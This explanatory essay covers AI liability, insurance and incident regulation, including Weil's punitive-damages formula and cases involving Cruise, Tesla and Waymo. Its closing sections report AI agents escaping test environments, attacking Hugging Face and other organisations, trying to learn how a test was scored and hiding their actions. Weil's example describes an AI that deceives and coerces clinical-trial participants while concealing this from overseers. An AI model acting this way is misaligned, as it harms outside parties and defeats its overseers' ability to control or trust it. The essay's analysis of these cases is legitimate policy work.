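Under Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, as long as no user or intermediary was to blame for what the AI system did. Some civil wrongs, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and many people doubt that AI systems have mental states. Weil explains that, under the bill, if a jury would infer the necessary state of mind from a human's conduct, it would presume the same of an AI system that acted that way, unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

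The bill would make claims much easier to prove when an agent breaks the law on its own initiative. Victims would need the agent's logs and the user's instructions, but they would not need an expert to testify about what a careful developer would have done. The bill would not help the hospital if the intruders meant to use Heron to attack it, because the developer pays only when the user is innocent.

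Federal proposals are broader. The AI LEAD Act, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create federal claims for defective design and failure to warn. In March 2026, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn included similar claims and a duty of care for developers in a wider draft AI law. These proposals would settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, but plaintiffs would still need evidence of a defect and of the harm it caused.

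In recommendations published the same month, the White House took the opposite position on one important point. It asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Depending on its wording, such a law could end claims like those over Tumbler Ridge before any court examined OpenAI's records.

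## Can liability deal with a disaster that has not happened yet?

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, thinks the threat of lawsuits should be the main incentive for developers to guard against AI disasters. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer or leave no working court to sue it in.

### Who has to estimate the risk?

Weil favours strict liability partly because lawmakers can adopt it before experts agree about AI's dangers. Developers that expect to pay for harm will also look for precautions, including some that no regulator has thought of. In the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he said that a developer that saw even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction should wait, perhaps six months, for better tools for understanding its model. Liability could encourage that delay without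 officials having to know which tools to wait for.

Economic theory supports part of this argument. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) explains that under strict liability a court only has to observe the harm, whereas under negligence it must also determine how much care the company should have taken and how much it took. But the company still has to choose its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x)h, where h is the size of the harm and p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending. To do this, it must estimate p(x).

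In the earlier example, Larkfield's $50 million safeguards were worthwhile because they lowered the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2 to 0.5 percent. If Larkfield's managers believe the chance would fall only from 0.2 to 0.05 percent, they expect the safeguards to save $15 million and will leave them out. They would do so even if Larkfield were certain to be sued after the harm and able to pay in full.

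Strict liability therefore moves the disagreement about risk from the legislature to the companies. That is an improvement if the companies know more than officials do, as Weil believes. However, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns of a "winner's curse", in which the companies that release the most are those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose five developers could each release an equally dangerous model, with an expected profit of $600 million and an expected harm of $1 billion. They estimate the harm at $300 million, $500 million, $900 million, $1.3 billion and $2 billion. Their estimates are right on average, but the two most optimistic developers release their models because they expect the profit to exceed the harm.

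Liability also gives companies too little reason to do safety research that their competitors could copy. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability is a poor tool for this kind of problem, and elsewhere he suggests prizes and subsidies.

### Making smaller cases pay for the larger risk

Ordinary damages cannot make a company take full account of a disaster it could never pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss) in "warning shots", smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

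The main example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

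The right award also depends on how likely a warning shot was. Suppose releasing Heron creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, so the expected harm is $100 million. If Larkfield could expect one warning shot for every ten such releases, each warning shot should carry $1 billion in punitive damages, so that Larkfield's expected payment per release (0.1 × $1 billion) equals the expected harm. By the same reasoning, Weil's $2 billion award is right only if the release could be expected to produce one such case.

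In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a more general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer could have expected to cause. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, E_P is 1, but if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

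Suppose half of Heron's expected warning shots involve deceiving its overseers, with an E of 1, and half involve bad medical advice, with an E of 0.2. Each warning shot does $10 million of harm. The average E is 0.6, so a deception case should carry about $1.67 billion in punitive damages and a medical case about $333 million. Larkfield's expected payment is still $100 million, but it now has more reason to prevent deception. Without this adjustment, a developer might prevent the cases that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the disaster. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

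Weil suggests courts could estimate C_T from the harm a system has actually done, but this shortcut would make the awards too small. If Heron's only warning shot did $10 million of harm, the formula would give punitive damages of $100 million. Since Larkfield would face such a case in only one release out of ten, it would expect to pay $10 million for a $100 million risk. The court has to use the harm the developer could have expected before release, which accounts for the chance of no harm.

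### What the jury would have to know

The table shows the punitive damages needed for each warning shot when a disaster would cost $10 trillion.

| Chance of disaster per release | One warning shot expected per release | 0.1 expected | 0.01 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
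| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

To choose a figure, the jury needs an estimate of the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil proposes that experts list the ways a system could cause one, then use model evaluations to judge whether the system was capable of each and how likely it was to do it. A licensing authority would need the same forecasts, and they would probably come from the same tests. These tests cannot yet show that the chance of disaster is below 1 percent, so they can hardly distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10,000.

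In one respect, the court needs a more precise forecast than the authority does. If Heron's benefits are worth $5 billion, the authority should approve it whenever the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is below about 1 in 2,000. It would make the same decision at 1 in 100,000 and at 1 in 10,000, but the correct punitive damages would be ten times as high at 1 in 10,000. But a jury's mistake only makes the developer pay too much or too little, while an authority's mistake may keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one onto it. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of disaster only for models that had hurt someone.

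Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury can make a better estimate because it has seen how the system failed. But his formula limits this advantage, because N is what a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of release. The failure can help experts decide which dangers to examine, but they should not raise their estimates because of it. The jury does gain access to the developer's internal records.

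Weil also thinks that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. That is true only if the developer can pay the highest awards. If a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $20 billion against a company that has only $10 billion, the average award is $10 billion, but the company expects to lose only $5 billion.

The developer's ability to pay limits the whole scheme. If a disaster could cause $10 trillion in losses and the developer can pay $10 billion, it can pay the correct award only if warning shots are at least a thousand times as common as disasters. If they are less common, the developer goes bankrupt before it has paid for the risk. The remedy therefore works best for remote disasters with frequent warning shots and worst for the most dangerous models.

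### Regulation first or liability first?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think liability should support regulation and fill the gap until it exists. They agree with Weil that courts can adapt to new technology and may be harder for the industry to capture than a single agency. But they doubt victims could often prove causation. They add that judges sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate", and that most claims settle before a court can develop the law.

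Weil accepts that judges may move too slowly, and wants legislatures to set the liability rules before any disaster. Developers would then know what to expect without waiting for years of lawsuits. But his proposal would also depend on legislatures acting in time, and whether they will is one of the main uncertainties about regulation.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that strict liability would discourage useful AI whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer. Weil would subsidize developers for those benefits rather than excuse them from paying for harm. This is reasonable in principle, but someone would have to estimate the benefits, and a developer that expected too small a subsidy might still abandon a useful model.

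Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability as one way to stop companies from avoiding tests whose results could be used against them in court, because it makes a company pay for harm regardless of what it knew. But near-miss damages partly bring the problem back, because Weil's N depends on what the developer knew or should have known. A worrying internal test could therefore add hundreds of millions of dollars to an award. A legal duty to run such tests would help, because a company could no longer keep its damages low by staying ignorant.

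Weil himself lists harms that liability would not reach. If a company publishes its model, competitors that learn from it may push others to rush to release something unsafe, but no court would hold the first company liable for that. A developer may also be unable to protect a model from a foreign government's hackers, however much it would have to pay after a theft. Weil would use regulation to address such harms, so the disagreement is largely about whether to rely mainly on liability or on regulation.

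### Constitutional limits

Under American law, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages must usually prove malice or recklessness. Weil thinks few victims of AI could prove either, since even ordinary negligence would be hard to prove. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in the 1990s that courts should instead increase damages to make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape liability. Courts have not adopted the idea, and Weil told Filan that he doesn't expect them to adopt his either. A state legislature could remove the malice or recklessness requirement by statute.

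A harder obstacle is that the Constitution limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court rejected a $2 million punitive award for a $4,000 loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times each participant's loss. If Heron's warning shot did $10 million of harm and the court limited punitive damages to nine times that amount, Larkfield would pay $90 million instead of $1 billion. Its expected payment would be $9 million for a risk worth $100 million.

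Some exceptions help Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than 500 times the actual loss, and the main opinion considered how much the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm must be to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not punish a company directly for injuring anyone else. Most of the expected harm in Weil's calculation would fall on people outside the case.

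Weil suggests that a statute could satisfy the Constitution by giving companies fair notice of the damages. That may answer the objection to very large awards, but it is less clear that it would answer the one in *Philip Morris*.

### Disasters without a warning

A warning shot must do enough harm for somebody to sue, but not so much that the company cannot pay. Filan doubted that the most dangerous systems would produce many warning shots, because a capable system might behave well until it could do serious harm and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems would pursue a narrow goal without caring whether they were caught, and others would try something ambitious and fail. He acknowledged that nobody knows how often this would happen.

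AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, which suggests that warning shots involving agents acting beyond their instructions may be fairly common. Warning shots involving biological weapons may be much rarer. Someone who used AI to try to make a virus and failed might injure nobody, so there would be no plaintiff. If Larkfield expected only one warning shot in every thousand releases, the award in the earlier example would have to rise from $1 billion to $100 billion.

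The policy can work even if the warnings never happen, since a developer that expects to pay for them will take precautions. But the developer has to believe they are likely. A company that is confident its model will either work well or cause a disaster has no reason to fear punitive damages, and Weil agrees that other policies would be necessary in that case.

### What an insurer needs to know

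Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with overconfident developers. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the required cover accordingly. The developer could release the model if it found an insurer willing to sell that cover at a price it could afford, or investors willing to put up the money. Because the insurer would have its own money at risk, it would have a reason to examine the model before release.

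To set a price, an insurer needs to know how likely a claim is, how large it might be, and how many claims could arrive together. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that it will have to pay out $1 billion, it needs $10 million a year for claims, plus its costs and a margin for error. A car insurer can calculate the chance from millions of past policies, but an insurer of AI disasters has no such record. If its experts put the chance anywhere between 0.1 and 5 percent, it needs somewhere between $1 million and $50 million a year for claims.

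Claims for ordinary AI harms are becoming easier to study. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found a 978 percent rise in AI-related lawsuits between 2021 and 2025. But most of these lawsuits are about issues such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so they are little help in estimating the chance of a disaster. One flaw could also affect many customers at once. If 10,000 businesses used Heron and each had $5 million of cover, their claims could total $50 billion.

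Insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares this effect with what insurers do to reduce losses. They can inspect a company, charge it more for poor safety, leave it to pay part of each claim, refuse cover or fund safety research. In some industries insurers have done these things well, but in others they have underpriced cover to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information.

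Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. These people cannot put pressure on the company by leaving it, as customers do when its product hurts them. He recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through a single mutual insurer that they would own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. He expects no such mutual to form unless the government intervenes.

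### The nuclear precedent

US nuclear plants are insured even though nobody can price the worst accident well. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay for an accident and requires plant operators to be covered up to that limit. Each plant site has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Insurers don't have to estimate the full harm from the worst accident, because neither they nor the operators would pay for harm above the limit.

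Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, only as an example of lawmakers replacing ordinary liability rules. Weil argues against copying it for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but removes the developer's reason to prevent the largest disasters. He adds that nuclear regulators know how to make plants safe, while nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

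The shared pool may be a better model for AI than the cap. Each operator may have to pay for another's accident, so it has a reason to care how well the others run their plants. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar proposal to make frontier AI companies share responsibility for each other's catastrophic failures, which would give them a reason to develop and share safety methods. The companies might also learn of dangers in a competitor's model that an outside insurer would miss. But if every company misjudged the risk in the same way, sharing the cost would not correct the mistake.

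### What insurers offered in 2026

Developers could not buy nearly as much insurance as Weil's proposal would require. In 2024 he put the limit of existing policies at around $10 billion, which would pay for roughly 1,000 deaths at the value US regulators place on a life. The limits for AI were much lower. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offered up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sold it.

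When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it similarly warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance had not fully paid even for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

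Many insurers were preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for injury, property damage and other harms arising from generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so this figure doesn't show how many customers had lost cover. According to the broker Aon, more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers did cover was "silent", meaning that the policies neither mentioned nor excluded it. Insurers had therefore taken on most of this risk without pricing it separately, so their premiums provide little evidence of its size.

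AI-specific insurance policies produce more evidence, because insurers often run simulations to measure how often a model makes mistakes. But some of these policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. These limits make the risk easier to price, but they exclude much of what people fear from general-purpose models.

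Insurance can also discourage companies from recording what they find. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer might refuse to cover a company's directors over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. This could make directors take such reports more seriously, but it could also make them prefer not to receive any.

If a law required Larkfield to have $100 billion of cover before it released Heron, no insurer could provide it, and few developers could raise the money themselves. Heron would stay off the market because nobody could price the risk, much as it would if a licensing authority required Larkfield to prove that Heron was safe. A requirement of $50 million would be far easier to meet but would give the insurer almost no reason to study the worst outcome. If a $10 trillion disaster had a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening, the insurer's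 expected payment for it would be $500, because its cover would be limited to $50 million. Near-miss damages could give the insurer more reason to investigate, but they are punitive, and some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages.

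## What can authorities do with incidents once a system is in use?

An authority that supervises a system already in use can build the record of past failures that AI insurers lack. When that record is bad enough, the authority can order a recall, impose a fine or suspend a permit. Regulators have done this for years with self-driving cars. In 2026 they also had to deal with AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers.

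### From an incident to a rate

A single incident proves that a failure is possible. To learn how common it is, an authority has to count the incidents and divide by a measure of use. Suppose investigators link Heron to 20 break-ins at hospitals. The rate is one break-in per 100,000 coding sessions if customers have used Heron for 2 million sessions, but one per 10 million if they have used it for 200 million. The authority could compare this rate with an older model's and judge whether withdrawing Heron would prevent enough harm to justify the disruption.

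Authorities often know neither the true number of incidents nor how much a system is used. If hospitals report only one in four break-ins, 20 reports mean 80 break-ins. If Larkfield keeps its usage figures secret, nobody outside the company can calculate a rate. A developer that reports every incident can also look more dangerous than one that reports only a few of its own.

However, authorities can make many decisions without knowing how often incidents occur. A single incident may reveal a defect that is bound to recur, or show that a company misled officials. Such evidence has influenced regulators of self-driving cars more than crash rates have.

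### Cruise loses its permits

California licenses self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public, and a second agency licenses taxi services. For the third DMV permit, a company had to certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe, but it did not have to prove statistically that they were safer than human drivers. The state therefore relied heavily on what happened after it issued the permits.

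In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and thought the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

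One crash showed that Cruise's software could respond to a collision by driving on with a person under the car, though it could not show whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers on average. Every Cruise car ran similar software, so one failure was evidence about the whole fleet, whereas one human driver's carelessness is little evidence about other drivers. Cruise recalled all 950 cars to change the software. An incident involving an AI model is informative for the same reason, since millions of customers may be using the same model.

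It was easier to prove that Cruise had left the dragging out of its crash reports than to prove that its cars were dangerous. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, for the omission, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Tesla's recall and the Benavides verdict

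Carmakers in the United States do not need federal approval before they sell a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) bears the burden of proof because it must find a safety defect before it can order a recall. In 2021 it began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

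NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes and found relevant patterns in 467. In many, an attentive driver would have had time to react, which suggested that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about 2 million cars and sent them software with more warnings.

NHTSA was looking for a repeated failure that a design change could reduce, so it did not need to know how many miles people had driven with Autopilot. It probably undercounted crashes, because Tesla mainly received data from those severe enough to set off devices such as airbags, and such devices go off in only about 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. These gaps in the data would have distorted a crash rate, but they did not weaken the evidence from the crashes NHTSA had examined. In April 2024 the agency opened a new investigation to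 determine whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the new software had also crashed.

The Benavides case concerned a single crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Juries rarely hear such cases because courts often dismiss them or Tesla settles (Fortune, 2025).

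In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and Tesla 33 percent. The judgment requires Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026).

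Much of the evidence concerned the crash itself, including data that the plaintiffs' expert recovered from the car's computer after Tesla had said it could not find them. The plaintiffs also wanted to use other Autopilot crashes to show a defect and prove that Tesla knew about the danger. Midpage's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, explains that courts apply a looser test of similarity when earlier accidents are used only to prove such knowledge. Even so, the judge admitted only three of the other crashes (Midpage), while NHTSA could look for a pattern in hundreds. She also limited the use of reports by federal accident investigators to their factual findings (Midpage).

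Tesla has appealed, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (ifeng, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $130 million.

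### Is Waymo safer than human drivers?

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has driven far enough for researchers to calculate crash rates, but doing so takes a lot of work. Federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, counting any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Human drivers do not report most such contacts.

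To make the numbers comparable, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, read descriptions of crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 incidents, 22 percent qualified (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). Of the qualifying incidents, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*). That is 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

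Waymo's own analysis covers 271 million miles to the end of June 2026 and compares its injury crashes with those of human drivers. The human figure includes an estimate of injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead. It found two injury claims and nine property damage claims over 25 million miles, compared with an estimated 26 and 78 for human drivers.

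| Study | Driverless miles | Measure | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes people would report to the police | 68% lower |
| Waymo, 2026 | 271 million | Crashes with injuries | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 2026 | 271 million | Crashes with serious injuries or deaths | 95% lower |
| Waymo and Swiss Re, 2024 | 25 million | Injury claims | 92% lower |
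| Waymo and Swiss Re, 2024 | 25 million | Property damage claims | 88% lower |

The five studies use different measures and all find a large difference, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate. But the studies overlap and two involve Waymo, so they are not five independent results. The places where the cars operate also have almost no snow, and Waymo's comparison cannot account for every difference, such as the time of day (Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*). There are still too few miles to compare deaths alone. At the US average rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over 271 million miles, so chance could strongly affect the comparison.

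Researchers cannot do the same for Waymo's competitors. California has collected crash reports since 2014 and the federal government since 2021, but *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) points out that companies have no general duty to report their mileage. The IIHS study could calculate a crash rate for Waymo alone, because Waymo volunteered its mileage. The study also warns that reading every crash description will become impossible as fleets grow. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an insurers' association wants more data, including how often claims arise and what repairs cost, before its members charge differently for automated miles.

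A low crash rate may not be enough to persuade officials to allow a self-driving service. Infobae reports that some large cities still hesitate to let Waymo operate because they fear traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs, concerns that more evidence on injuries would not address.

### AI agents that attacked outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental AI models in an environment it believed was isolated. Agents running on those models escaped and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably done it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hugging Face knew somebody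 had attacked it, but OpenAI's records held the best evidence of who had done it and why.

An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, also reported that the agents tried to hide what they had done (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*).

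At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission during tests (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*). The first incident was in April, according to Anadolu Agency. California also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). OpenAI's known incidents include access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them (Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

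According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number of tests is not public, so the rate is unknown. It would be about one in 125 if OpenAI ran 10,000 comparable tests, and about one in 125,000 if it ran 10 million. A regulator would also need to know how serious each case was, and California says OpenAI has refused to provide the details.

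The incidents show that the danger is real, and they affect what companies can foresee. OpenAI called the July attack "unprecedented". California calls it "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness. Both could be true, because the first attack of its kind can still be foreseeable. OpenAI would find it much harder to call a similar attack in 2027 a surprise.

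### Investigations, pauses and claims

OpenAI itself acted first, pausing part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after another incident, it suspended more training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A regulator could not easily have obtained such a quick response, but the company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume.

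An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, but the incidents may have changed what the agency was looking for. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats in Congress plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents once the party takes control in January. A new cross-party group in the House also intends to assess the causes of AI failures soon after they happen.

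State officials used laws written long before AI agents existed. In August a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order safer testing and make the company surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

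California can prove the first claim without showing how often agents escape. It needs OpenAI's statements about its safeguards and records showing that the company acted differently. The nuisance claim is harder to prove because the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and a judge would need some idea of how likely that harm is to weigh the two.

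The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named OpenAI companies would owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, they would owe $5 billion. The size of the penalty may therefore depend more on evidence about OpenAI's promises than on evidence about its agents.

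Hugging Face, the direct victim, has not sued. Clément Delangue, who runs the company, said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing resources, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A company may therefore leave others to enforce the law even when it has clear evidence of an attack.

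Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group, filed the first lawsuit over the attack in September, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The agents did not attack the group, so it has to show another injury. It claims that it had to divert resources to explain the incident to regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court has accepted diverted resources as grounds for some suits by organisations, but the group must still prove what it spent and why.

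Others want courts to restrict future development. Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails (Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*). In November the consumer group Public Citizen and other organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to make them pause AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. A court that granted such a request would make much the same judgement as a licensing authority, but those asking for the pause would have to prove it was justified.

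### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can test a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model.

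The Commission normally starts by asking for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, it can evaluate the model itself. If that evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can order measures to reduce the risk. A near miss or a worrying test could be enough, without proof that the model has already harmed anyone. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models without relying on developers' results (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

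The European Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler warns that a document titled "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggests.

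The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In October the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies. A request for information does not mean it has found a breach (Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)).

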